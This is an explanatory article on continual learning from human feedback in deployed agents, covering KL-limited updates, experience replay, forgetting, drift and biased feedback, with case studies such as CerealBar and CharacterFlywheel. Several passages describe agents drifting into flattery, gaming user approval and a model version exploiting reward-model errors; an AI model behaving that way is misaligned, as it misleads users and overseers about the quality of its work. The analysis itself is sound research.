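# Continual learning from human feedback in deployed agents: conservative updates, experience replay and long-run drift

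## How an agent learns from its users, and two ways it can go wrong

Continual learning from human feedback means training an AI agent on its users' reactions after its release. An agent here is any program that chooses outputs or actions in response to what it receives, such as a chatbot or a game character that carries out orders. Most language models do not learn this way, because their developers freeze the weights (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) after training and before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling such a model it did a good job changes none of its weights. A chatbot that appears to remember a user is usually reading notes from a separate database.

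An agent that keeps learning after deployment can learn what people want from the requests they actually make. It can also get worse in two ways: new training can destroy a skill it already had, and many small updates can add up to behaviour nobody would have chosen. These failures have different causes, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the other.

### One deployment round

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing outputs. In symbols it is a table of probabilities, far too large to write down, which the weights determine:

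π(y | x) = the probability that the agent gives output y to input x

A deployment round begins when the developer serves one fixed version of the policy to users. They send it requests, it replies, and some of them react by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, correcting a mistake, or keeping or deleting the code it wrote. The developer turns each reaction into a reward, a number r(x, y) that represents how good output y was as a response to input x. The simplest rule is r = +1 for a thumbs-up and r = −1 for a thumbs-down. The developer then trains the policy to raise the average reward, J = E[r(x, y)], where E is the average over users' inputs and the policy's outputs.

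Most outputs never receive a reaction, so many developers put a reward model in between. This is a second network, which they train on the feedback they have and then use to score outputs that nobody rated. The common version learns from pairs of replies in which a person picked the better one:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

If the network scores one reply 2 and the other 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), stresses that the resulting reward is at best a proxy for what the developer wants, and that training an agent too hard to maximize it does damage.

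The update itself often uses a policy gradient, a formula for the direction in which to change the weights:

∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that would make output y more probable. The formula multiplies it by the reward, so a well-rated output becomes more likely and a badly rated one less likely. Take an agent with two possible replies, A and B, and a single weight θ that sets the probability of A to 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)). Suppose θ = 0, so the two replies are equally likely, and a user sees A and rewards it with +1. The gradient is 0.5, and a step of that size raises the probability of A from 50% to 62%, whatever the user's reason for the reward.

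After the update, the developer should run a release check, a test that the new version must pass before it reaches users. Then the next round begins. Rounds vary greatly in size. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes updating after every preference pair from updating after a very large batch, and chooses the batch because updating a language model is expensive.

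Learning from users after release predates the current chatbots. Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* describes Monolith, a ByteDance recommendation system that keeps training after release. One process reads user actions as they arrive and periodically copies the new parameters to the servers that handle user requests. The same article covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta designed to improve from its users' feedback, although it was unclear whether Meta had ever switched the updates on. For agents that act, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a four-step loop (deploy and collect feedback, update the reward model, train a new agent, evaluate and repeat). It reports two rounds of this loop on one task, building towers on request, starting from 55,000 episodes with human partners.

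Anthropic ran something close to the full loop on language models in the same year. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes training new reward models and policies roughly once a week and returning the new policies to crowdworkers for more feedback. The crowdworkers were instructed to choose between two replies at every step of a conversation, so missing feedback was much less of a problem than it is with ordinary users. In each iteration, the team trained a new model on old and new comparisons together, whereas other loops keep training the previous model. To check that the gain did not come from more data alone, they trained two policies of 52 billion weights on datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from early models, while two thirds of the other came from later,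 better ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. However, their preferences between versions did not match the reward models' predictions, which was an early warning about proxies.

Weekly is no longer fast. Cursor, which sells coding assistants, updates some of its models several times a day.

### Measuring and limiting a change of policy

A developer who wants to keep updates small needs a measure of size. The usual choice is the KL divergence, which compares the output probabilities of two policies:

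KL(new ‖ old) = Σ π_new(y) · ln( π_new(y) / π_old(y) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs, and the unit is the nat. Suppose an agent gives short and long answers equally often, and training raises the share of long ones to 90%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If training raises the share only to 60%, the divergence is about 0.02 nats. The divergence does not measure whether a change helps users. A drop to 10% long answers also gives about 0.37 nats, whichever length users need.

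A conservative update limits how far training may move the policy, or its weights, from an earlier version, called the anchor. One common form subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the new policy and the anchor. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes two others. One penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and the other trains the new version to reproduce the old one's outputs.

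The choice of anchor, the policy from which distance is measured, matters as much as the limit. Suppose the agent above goes from 50% long answers to 90% in four updates of ten points each. With a moving anchor, which is reset to the latest version each time, each update measures between 0.02 and 0.04 nats, so a developer who allows 0.04 per update would approve all four. These distances add up to about 0.10 nats, yet the last version is 0.37 nats from the first. A fixed anchor, which stays at the original policy, would have stopped the agent during the second update, when the distance passes 0.08 nats. But it would also block the change if users needed long answers.

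Feedback is on-policy if the version in training produced the outputs that people rated, and off-policy if another version did. Even fresh feedback becomes slightly off-policy after the first training step on it, because the weights have changed. The standard correction is to multiply each example by an importance weight, the ratio π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x). If the share of long answers has risen from 50% to 90%, an old rating of a long answer counts 1.8 times and an old rating of a short answer counts 0.2 times. The correction is exact on average, provided that the old policy gave every output some chance, but it can be very noisy. If the old version gave an output 1% of the time and the new one gives it 50% of the time, a single user's click counts 50 times. The developer can compute both probabilities because it has both policies.

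Experience replay means training on stored past interactions alongside new ones, which deliberately includes some off-policy data. Bai and colleagues used a form of it when they mixed old and new comparisons. Some systems store no real examples and have a model generate substitutes. Hou and colleagues describe one recipe that mixes in a small share of text from the original distribution and adjusts the learning rate. With it, models of 405 million and 10 billion weights learned from new text with almost no loss of performance on the old.

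### Forgetting and drift

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new data. A neural network's abilities share weights, so an update that improves performance on new data also changes weights that older abilities depend on. If the new data contain no examples of an old ability, the training signal does not reflect the damage to it.

How badly a model forgets depends on its size and the training method, and the evidence on size is mixed. Bai and colleagues found that training on human feedback lowered small models' scores on standard language tests, while models of 13 and 52 billion weights improved on questions posed without examples and held steady on those posed with a few. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment by Luo and co-workers in which forgetting worsened as models grew from one to seven billion weights. Both results could be right, because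 Luo's models learned from instruction data and Bai's by reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues also caution that the feedback may have suited large models better, because the crowdworkers had talked to 52-billion-weight models. Some apparent forgetting is recoverable. Hou and colleagues report work by Zheng and co-workers on "spurious forgetting", in which the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task.

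Drift is cumulative change in behaviour over many updates, whether or not any ability is lost. Forgetting and drift can each occur alone. If a support agent answers in English and Portuguese, and a single update on English tax questions ruins its Portuguese, that is forgetting without drift. Suppose instead that users of another assistant reward replies that agree with them slightly more often than replies that correct them. After thirty updates the assistant endorses nearly every plan users propose, though it translates and solves equations as well as before. A release check that tested only translation and mathematics would pass all thirty versions. Drift is catastrophic if it ends in seriously harmful or useless behaviour even though each update looked acceptable. This assistant has also learned feedback gaming, which means earning approval in ways that do not serve the user.

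The usual measures of continual learning suit the first case. An experimenter trains a model on tasks in sequence and tests it on all of them after each stage. The percentages below are invented.

| Tested after | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Training on task 1 | 80 | 30 | 28 |
| Training on task 2 | 70 | 85 | 35 |
| Training on task 3 | 60 | 80 | 90 |

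Final performance is the average of the last row, 76.7. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best earlier score to its final score, over every task but the last. Scores dropped 20 points on task 1 and 5 on task 2, so forgetting is 12.5. Forgetting can be negative if training on a later task improves performance on an earlier one. Transfer to later tasks is the head start that earlier training gives. Before training on each task, the model scored 30 on task 2 and 35 on task 3, compared with 25 for the untrained model, an average gain of 7.5.

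All three measures (final performance, forgetting and transfer) depend on someone knowing the right answers. A deployed agent's users don't set fixed tasks, and if they reward flattery, a model that keeps getting better at flattery will score well on all three. Detecting this requires testing for flattery directly, against a standard that doesn't come from the same feedback.

### When only some users leave a rating

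Drift can come from which users respond, even when those users have good taste. Feedback is selective when only some interactions produce it, because users choose whether to give it or because the agent's behaviour affects whether it arises.

In an invented example, reply style A satisfies 700 of 1,000 users, and 2% of both the satisfied and the dissatisfied users leave a rating. The developer receives 14 positive ratings and 6 negative ones, so 70% are positive, which matches the true satisfaction rate. Style B satisfies 600 of 1,000 users. 6% of its satisfied users leave a rating, perhaps because B ends on a warm note that invites one, while the rate among its dissatisfied users is still 2%. The developer receives 36 positive ratings and 8 negative ones, so 82% are positive. Training on these ratings moves the policy towards B, the worse style. If a positive rating counts as +1, a negative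 one as −1 and silence as 0, B's relative advantage grows, because the average reward per user is 0.008 for A and 0.028 for B. Having a hundred times as many users would not change these proportions.

The safeguards against forgetting do not correct this error. A KL limit only slows the move towards B, and a replay buffer of old ratings repeats the same selection.

The natural remedy is to give a rating more weight the less likely its user was to leave it. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, showed how well this works when the probabilities are known. They took a complete table of film ratings, revealed about 5% of it with high ratings more likely to appear, and compared two flawed predictors. One mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and the other made the same mistake with an equal number of four-star films. The true average errors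 were 0.102 stars for the first and 0.026 for the second, but the revealed ratings alone gave 0.011 and 0.173, making the worse predictor look better. Dividing each error by the probability that its rating would appear recovered the true values, but Schnabel and colleagues knew those probabilities because they had set them.

For style B, the correct calculation is 36 / 0.06 = 600 satisfied users and 8 / 0.02 = 400 dissatisfied ones, but the developer cannot do it without knowing the rating rate for each group. Finding those rates requires knowing how many users were satisfied, which is what the developer is trying to estimate. The developer can see only that 44 of 1,000 users left a rating, and dividing both counts by that overall rate of 4.4% leaves the satisfied share at 82%. The same counts of 36 and 8 would also appear if B satisfied 900 users and 4% of them rated, along with 8% of the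 other 100, or if it satisfied 360 users and 10% of them rated, along with 1.25% of the other 640. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes the problem as "two equations in three unknowns". Importance weights do not help, because they correct for which policy wrote the reply, not for how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to rate it.

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, work out what the ratings establish without any assumptions about the users who gave none. The lower limit treats all of these silent users as dissatisfied, and the upper limit treats them all as satisfied. The true share of satisfied users then lies between 3.6% and 99.2% for style B and between 1.4% and 99.4% for style A. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so the ratings alone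 cannot show which style satisfies more users.

There is also no standard direction in which to correct for users who leave no feedback. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions on eBay, where 99% of the comments buyers left were positive. They estimated that only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, and that most of the rest were mildly dissatisfied and tended not to comment. Their method relies on eBay buyers and sellers rating each other, whereas a chatbot does not rate its users. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, assume the opposite bias for language models, where unhappy users are more likely to leave feedback. They cite a deployed system with 34% positive feedback and a true quality of 83%, though that figure rests on an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-authored.

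Morandi and Viswanathan propose correcting the ratings with outside knowledge of how people use the buttons. They took a public set of model replies with quality scores from GPT-4, by which 62.5% were good, and simulated users who rated selectively. The plain average of the ratings put the share of good replies at 26%, and reweighting by each topic's response rate raised it to 38%. A statistical model with rough prior guesses (about 7% of satisfied users respond, and dissatisfied ones respond 2.5 times as often) gave 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%. The test favoured this model, because 7% is also the midpoint of the range from which the simulation drew its basic response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that such guesses carry over from one model version to the next as long as the buttons stay the same. Style B is a counterexample, because the reply changed while the buttons stayed the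 same. Training on ratings rewards an agent for finding replies of that kind, so the guesses are least safe in systems that learn from the corrected ratings.

The developer has two other sources of information. Chen and colleagues have a language model read each conversation and estimate how satisfied the customer was, even if the customer left no rating. In partly simulated tests on real customer-service dialogues, this narrowed the limits by about 89%. The method assumes that, among equally satisfied customers, the estimate is unrelated to who leaves a rating. A warm closing line could break that assumption by raising both the estimate and the chance of a rating. The developer can also pay people to grade a random sample of conversations, which Morandi and Viswanathan recommend as a check on their own estimates. With random sampling, users don't choose which conversations are graded, but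 a grader's verdict may still differ from how satisfied the user was.

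## An instruction-following agent trained by its players over eleven rounds

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) describes an agent deployed with real people over eleven rounds. The agent played CerealBar, a game in which two partners move around a shared 3D world and collect sets of three cards that differ in colour, shape and number. A human leader makes the plan and types instructions for the agent, which is the follower and sees only part of the world. At each step, the agent moves forward or backward, turns left or right, or stops to signal that it has finished.

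The leader can press a "good" or "bad" button at any moment while the follower moves. A reboot button ends the attempt, counts as a negative signal and clears any waiting instructions. The leaders were 108 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who knew that their feedback would train later versions. Their pay rose with the game score, which gave them a reason to want a competent follower, and the better-paid expert group had to give feedback on more than 75% of their instructions.

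### From button presses to rewards

Each press counts as +1 or −1. People take a moment to react, so Suhr and Artzi subtracted 0.2 seconds from the time of each press before matching it to an action:

rᵢ = sign( sum of the presses f for which tᵢ < t_f − 0.2 ≤ tᵢ₊₁ )

Here tᵢ is when the leader sees action i begin, and t_f is when the leader presses the button. Suppose the follower starts turning left at 10.0 seconds and walking forward at 10.7, and the leader presses "bad" at 10.8. The corrected time is 10.6, so the press counts against the turn. An action with no presses, or with equal numbers of good and bad presses, yields no training example.

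This rule gave a reward to 63.1% of actions. Leaders often wait to see where the follower is heading before they judge it, so Suhr and Artzi gave each unrated action the reward of the next rated one, if that came within eight actions. They did not carry a negative reward for stopping back to earlier actions. They also used the rules of the game to catch mistaken presses. For example, they discarded praise for an action that left the pair with cards that could not form a set. Coverage rose to 82.2% of actions, while a hand check of 100 instructions found that the share of wrong rewards stayed at about 7%.

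Inherited rewards can reinforce inefficient routes. If the follower takes a detour and the leader praises it when it reaches the card, the last steps of the detour also earn +1. Over the eleven rounds, six of the seven kinds of error that Suhr and Artzi tracked became rarer. Inefficient routes did not, and inherited praise may be part of the reason.

### Complete replay, and its cost

The first version learned from 8,790 instructions in 456 games between two humans. After each round, Suhr and Artzi discarded the weights and trained a new network from scratch on those demonstrations and all the feedback collected so far. For an action a, taken after instruction x with view o, the update was:

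Δ = c · r · ∇ log π(a | x, o), with c = min( 1, π(a | x, o) / π_served(a | x, o) )

This is the policy gradient with an importance weight, where π_served is the version that took the action in front of the player. The weight is at most 1. Demonstrations always have r = +1 and c = 1.

The weight c matters most for actions that players marked down. Suppose an agent has two replies and one parameter, and a player marks down reply A when its probability is 50%. The push against A has size 0.5. After training has cut A's probability to 1%, the push would be 0.99 without c, so training would go on suppressing an action that the agent had almost stopped taking. With c = 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, the push falls to about 0.02. In a large network, leaving out c can make the gradients explode, which is why Suhr and Artzi included it. The cap at 1 applies when the action has become more likely since the player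 saw it. Without the cap, a praised action would count for more and more as training raised its probability, and the network would overfit to it. With the cap, the correction is no longer exact on average.

Training each network from scratch on all the data amounts to experience replay with a buffer that never discards anything. Newer data cannot overwrite what a network learned from older data, because no network is trained in successive updates. An old skill can still weaken if its examples become a smaller share of the data, and the demonstrations had shrunk to about a sixth of all instructions by the end. Each new version also discards the previous version's weights and any errors in them, but the behaviour those errors produced stays in the data. Nothing limited how far a new version could move from the last one. The demonstrations came closest to doing so, along with a small set of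 held-out human games used to decide when to stop training each network.

The method suited a small network and a few thousand games. Each version of the follower consisted of ten networks that voted on every action. Each network took about 28.9 hours to train on one consumer graphics card, or roughly 290 hours per version. Training time also grows as data accumulates. If every round adds the same amount of data, ten rounds of full retraining process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 rounds' worth, compared with 10 for training on new data alone. With daily updates for a year, full retraining would process 183 times as much data as training on new data alone. The developer would also have to store every user's interactions indefinitely. Later systems replay a small share of old data or keep a buffer of limited size.

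Complete replay also assumes that an old rating still means what it meant when the user gave it. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined ratings from 50 people who each watched agents learn for 5 to 10 minutes per game, and found that similar behaviour often received very different scores. They think people reward exploration early on and expect results later. Their plots are stronger evidence for the inconsistency than for its cause, because they show each rating's value but not when the person gave it. To address the inconsistency, Ji and Chen compare only ratings from the same five seconds or so and treat small differences as ties. Suhr and Artzi pooled all their ratings without any such correction.

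### How much of the improvement came from the players

The eleven rounds produced 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, and cost just under $16,000. To measure accuracy, Suhr and Artzi had workers watch a random sample of 800 completed instructions per round and judge whether the follower had done what the leader asked. They counted every rebooted instruction as a failure. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, and the average game score from 3.3 to 5.3. Progress leveled off after the sixth round, which Suhr and Artzi attribute to the limits of their network.

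The players' feedback also improved, with the share of actions receiving positive feedback rising from 44.9% to 60.3% and the share receiving negative feedback falling from 10.1% to 4.7%. This would be weak evidence on its own, since players might have become more generous. The accuracy figures don't have that problem because they come from separate judgements of a random sample.

The leaders were also learning, through repeated play, which instructions the follower handles well. A rise between round one and round eleven therefore mixes improvement by the agent with adaptation by its users. To separate the two, Suhr and Artzi redeployed the first agent alongside the last one, assigning games at random without telling players which agent they had. Over 571 games, the first agent scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%. The first agent's weights had not changed since round one, so its gain of 3.7 points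 since then came from the players. That is roughly a fifth of the total improvement, and the remaining 13.2 points are the new agent's advantage over the old one with the same players.

The division is not exact. These players had adapted to a series of improving followers, and some of their habits may have suited the last agent better than the first, so the 13.2 points may include some benefit from that match. But any developer can copy the design, and without it they would credit a continually updated agent with what its users have learned.

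The players' instructions also changed. Those that named a single card rose from 81.5% to 88.7% of the total, while those that named several fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. Suhr and Artzi suggest that players avoided multi-card instructions because they are hard and one mistake leads to others. Leaders also left more of the walking to the follower. If users stop asking for what an agent does badly, its measured accuracy rises and it collects fewer examples of the tasks it most needs to practise. A fixed test set keeps such changes from affecting measured accuracy. On held-out instructions from games between humans, the agent's score rose from 39.7 to a peak of 46.4 out of 100, on a measure that requires the right cards and deducts points for stopping in the wrong place. The agent therefore improved at its original task too, but by less than the live figures suggest.

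### What happened without negative feedback

In a second experiment, Suhr and Artzi ran five versions of the method side by side for five rounds, with 200 games per version in each round. Every worker played with all five versions.

Passing rewards back to unrated actions made little difference. It gave an early lead (80.3% against 78.1% in round three), but the simpler rule soon caught up. Replacing the feedback with an equal number of extra games between humans gave similar accuracy over the three rounds with enough data, so ratings, which were cheaper to collect, were about as useful as demonstrations. A version that started from about a quarter of the demonstrations improved from 34.8% to 64.2%, but its first users had a poor experience and rated only 2% of their first-round games positively.

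Discarding negative feedback hurt performance from around round three. In round four this version scored 76.8%, against 81.0% with the full method, and it drew more negative presses and reboots. Suhr and Artzi deleted the negative presses before passing rewards back to earlier actions, so an action that a player had marked down became unrated and could receive a positive reward from a later one. Some of the loss may come from these false positives rather than from the missing information.

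### Feedback decoded from players' replies

Most users don't press feedback buttons, but many react in words. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) built a training loop that needs only those reactions. In their game, a human speaker and a model see the same ten tangrams (abstract shapes made from puzzle pieces) in different orders. The speaker describes three to five of them, usually one at a time, and the model has ten turns to select exactly that set. A speaker who writes "no, that is a bird, try again" gives the model feedback without intending to.

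The player was Idefics2, an open model with 8 billion weights that handles text and images. Chen and colleagues first trained it on 90 successful turns from games between humans. After each round, an untouched copy of Idefics2 read the conversations and labelled each of the player's actions based on the messages that followed. The copy could judge these reactions even though it would have failed at the task itself, because recognising "try again" as a complaint is much easier than recognising a tangram. One setup used two labels, positive and negative, and the other added neutral. Human annotators checked a sample. When the copy used two labels and called a reaction positive, the annotators judged it positive or neutral more than 90% of the time. The main mistakes were wrongly negative labels, which made up about 15% of all labels.

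The decoder stayed frozen, so its interpretation of users could not drift with the policy. Chen and colleagues regard the freezing as a limitation because it also kept the decoder from improving.

They combined the two label sets with three training methods. The first imitates actions with positive labels and ignores the rest. The second is a policy gradient method with rewards of +1, 0 and −0.1 that applies an importance weight only to the negative examples. The third is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single outputs marked as desirable or undesirable. The table gives the percentages of games won, each based on about 330 games.

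| Training method | Labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of positive actions | 2 | 31 | 55 | 67 | 79 |
| Imitation of positive actions | 3 | 31 | 56 | 68 | 74 |
| Policy gradient | 2 | 31 | 50 | 64 | 71 |
| Policy gradient | 3 | 31 | 57 | 62 | 70 |
| KTO | 2 | 31 | 45 | 52 | 47 |
| KTO | 3 | 31 | 50 | 62 | 66 |

Only the two-label version of KTO did not keep improving over three rounds. After its second update, it began to produce meaningless commands, such as one to deselect the word "select". Chen and colleagues changed its loss weights and blocked malformed outputs, which stopped the meaningless commands but did not restore quality. With samples of this size, its fall from 52% to 47% could be chance, but the 19-point gap between it and the three-label version is too large to be explained that way.

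The researchers suspect that KTO copes badly with repeated fine-tuning. The other two methods started afresh each round on all the data, whereas KTO continued from its previous weights because that had worked better in pilot tests. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the method from that of sequential updating. Sequential updating alone was not enough to cause the failure, since the three-label version of KTO was also updated this way and improved every time. But that version discarded the ambiguous reactions, which the two-label decoder had to classify as positive or negative.

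Only the best version, imitation with two labels, went on for three more rounds. Its win rate stalled at 77% in the fourth and fifth rounds and reached 82% in the sixth. A separate run with more trainable weights did slightly better in the stalled rounds, but its progress still slowed. Pairs of humans won every game. Chen and colleagues brought back their starting model in the last round. It won 33% of its games, compared with 31% at the beginning, so adaptation by the players explains almost none of the gain.

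Negative feedback helped in CerealBar but seemed to hinder the tangram player's learning. The number of possible actions probably matters. The CerealBar follower chooses among five actions, so ruling one out narrows the choice considerably, whereas ruling out one of the more than a thousand possible selections from ten tangrams narrows it very little. The tangram decoder's mistakes were also mostly on the negative side, and only the two more complicated training methods used its negative examples.

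Ordinary conversation is harder to learn from than either game. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted feedback from two large collections of real chatbot conversations. They tested whether a model learns more from what users said was wrong than from whether they were pleased or displeased. The content of the feedback helped on short questions written by people for a standard test, but not on longer and more complex ones.

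### Repeated updates in commercial products

Companies have since run similar loops on a larger scale. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 customer-support employees rated a model's suggested replies and sources while working on more than 5,000 cases. The time needed to update the model fell from three months to weeks. The pilot also tested replay by training the previous version on either a mixture of old and new ratings or new ratings alone. With the mixture, the share of relevant documents among the top eight retrieved was 8% higher on old cases and 4% higher on recent ones, so replay improved performance on new cases as well as protecting it on old ones. Zhao and colleagues caution that the study was short.

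*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest recent series, 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies, and signals from real users helped to select training examples. Meta tested each new version in a seven-day randomised trial, and seven of the eight released versions raised engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the product.

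Version 12 was the exception. With real users, one engagement measure hardly moved and the other dropped by 2.9%. The usual offline check was the win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's. Version 12's win rate jumped to 70.7% on prompts from public users, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but fell to 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they set a target win rate of 60% and a ceiling of 65%. This is in effect a conservative update that limits the predicted improvement instead of the KL divergence. The next three versions all raised engagement, which is encouraging but a small sample.

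These weekly tests compared each new version with the current one. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the model updates do not account for all of the cumulative rise in engagement. A randomised comparison of the first and last versions, as in CerealBar, would show how much of the rise the updates caused, but it would still measure only engagement, which can also rise when a character flatters its users.

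### Other abilities, hostile users and longer use

Neither game study provides much evidence about catastrophic forgetting outside its own game. The CerealBar network had no other abilities to lose. Chen and colleagues write that training on tangrams probably weakened Idefics2's other abilities, but they did not measure the loss.

The two studies also had no hostile users. Both screened their workers and paid them more when the agent succeeded, so sabotaging it would have lost them money. On an open service, someone could praise harmful answers until the agent learned to give them, and Chen and colleagues warn that a naive version of their method would be vulnerable to this. Suhr and Artzi leave open what happens when newcomers join after the agent and its regular players have adapted to each other.

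The other gap is time, since Chen and colleagues collected their data over four weeks. The evidence for longer periods comes from simulated users. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulated "lives" of two weeks to a year, in which a small language model did 30 tasks a day. Every night the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted and replayed the 150 most recent training examples. When the model judged its own work, its performance improved and then declined.

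Kongsilp also tried a frozen judge that was given only the user's request and reaction, much like the tangram decoder. One version counted polite thanks for a failed attempt as approval, and three of its five lives collapsed after learning from such mistakes on the first night. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks of an online shopping task, it kept four of five lives close to a model trained on true outcomes. By day 60, performance had fallen to the level of self-judging because there were too few lessons, although they were still clean. Across 97 of the two-week shopping lives, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to end worse (rank correlation −0.81).

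In a customer-service task, the simulated customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that the customer had thanked the model for. By contrast, players in CerealBar and the tangram game could see immediately whether the agent had picked the right card or shape.

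## How far an update moves a model, and how much the model forgets

Suhr and Artzi put no limit on how far a new CerealBar follower could move from the last one. Developers of language models usually limit this movement, most often with a penalty on the KL divergence from an anchor model. Experiments link smaller movements to less forgetting, although the penalty contributes little to that reduction. Whether the penalty prevents drift depends on how the anchor changes between rounds.

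### The price of leaving the anchor

With a KL penalty, the developer trains the policy π to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_anchor)

The number β is the price of one nat, in units of reward. The policy with the highest J is

π*(y | x) = π_anchor(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, show why by rewriting the objective as J = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Nothing the policy does can change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*.

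Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 10% of its replies, and flattering replies earn 0.2 more reward than others. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.2), or 1.22. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1.22:9, so 11.9% of replies are flattering after the update. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(2), or 7.4, and 45% of replies are flattering.

Many developers also limit the individual training steps. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for learning from human feedback, does this by clipping. For each output it maximises

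min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), with ρ = π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

Here π_old is the version of the model that produced the current batch of outputs, and the advantage A is how much better than expected the output scored. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops improving once a good output's probability has risen by 20% or a bad output's has fallen by 20%. In language models, the rule applies to each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

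Clipping discourages large steps but doesn't limit the total distance the model moves, because π_old changes with every batch. If each batch multiplies an output's probability by 1.2, an output that starts at 1% reaches 95% after 25 batches.

Most of the experiments below used a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several replies to the same prompt and computes each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that reply's reward. The GRPO objective in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) includes both safeguards, a clipped ratio to the recent policy and a penalty on KL divergence from a fixed one.

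### Predicting forgetting from distance

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether a model that moves less also forgets less. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on maths problems, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can in a simulator. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, or imitating example answers. Others learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward based only on whether their own attempts succeeded and with no KL penalty. The researchers then tested the language models on unrelated skills such as common sense, coding and following instructions, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

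The trade-off between learning and forgetting depends on training settings, so researchers trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, then compared the best trade-offs from each method. Reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most sharply in maths, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses in old skills. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, so using a larger model did not help.

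Shenfeld and colleagues needed many more runs to look for the cause than would be practical with a language model, so they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. An answer counted as correct if it was odd or even to match the digit, so the network could label a picture of a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many policies could therefore score perfectly, some close to the original and others far from it.

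The divergence between the original and final networks, measured only on digits, predicted how much the network forgot about clothing. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). For the language models, R² was 0.71. These results use KL(old ‖ new), the reverse of the direction in the penalty above, but the penalty's direction gave a similar R² on the digits (0.93). Measures of how far the weights had moved gave only 0.34 to 0.58, which is discouraging for safeguards that penalise changes to individual weights. Developers can also measure the divergence on new data without knowing which old skills are at risk.

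Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the distance a policy moves causes forgetting or only predicts it. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives 30% to the label 4, 20% to 2, 10% to 0, 5% each to 6 and 8, and 30% to odd digits. The closest policy with a perfect score drops the odd digits and divides the other probabilities by 0.7, a move of 0.36 nats. In one of the supervised runs, the training label for every even digit was 0. Learning that rule also gives a perfect score, but it moves the policy by ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. When Shenfeld and colleagues drew the training labels from the closest perfect policy, supervised fine-tuning forgot less than reinforcement learning. In this small network, reinforcement learning's advantage in forgetting therefore came from staying close to the original policy.

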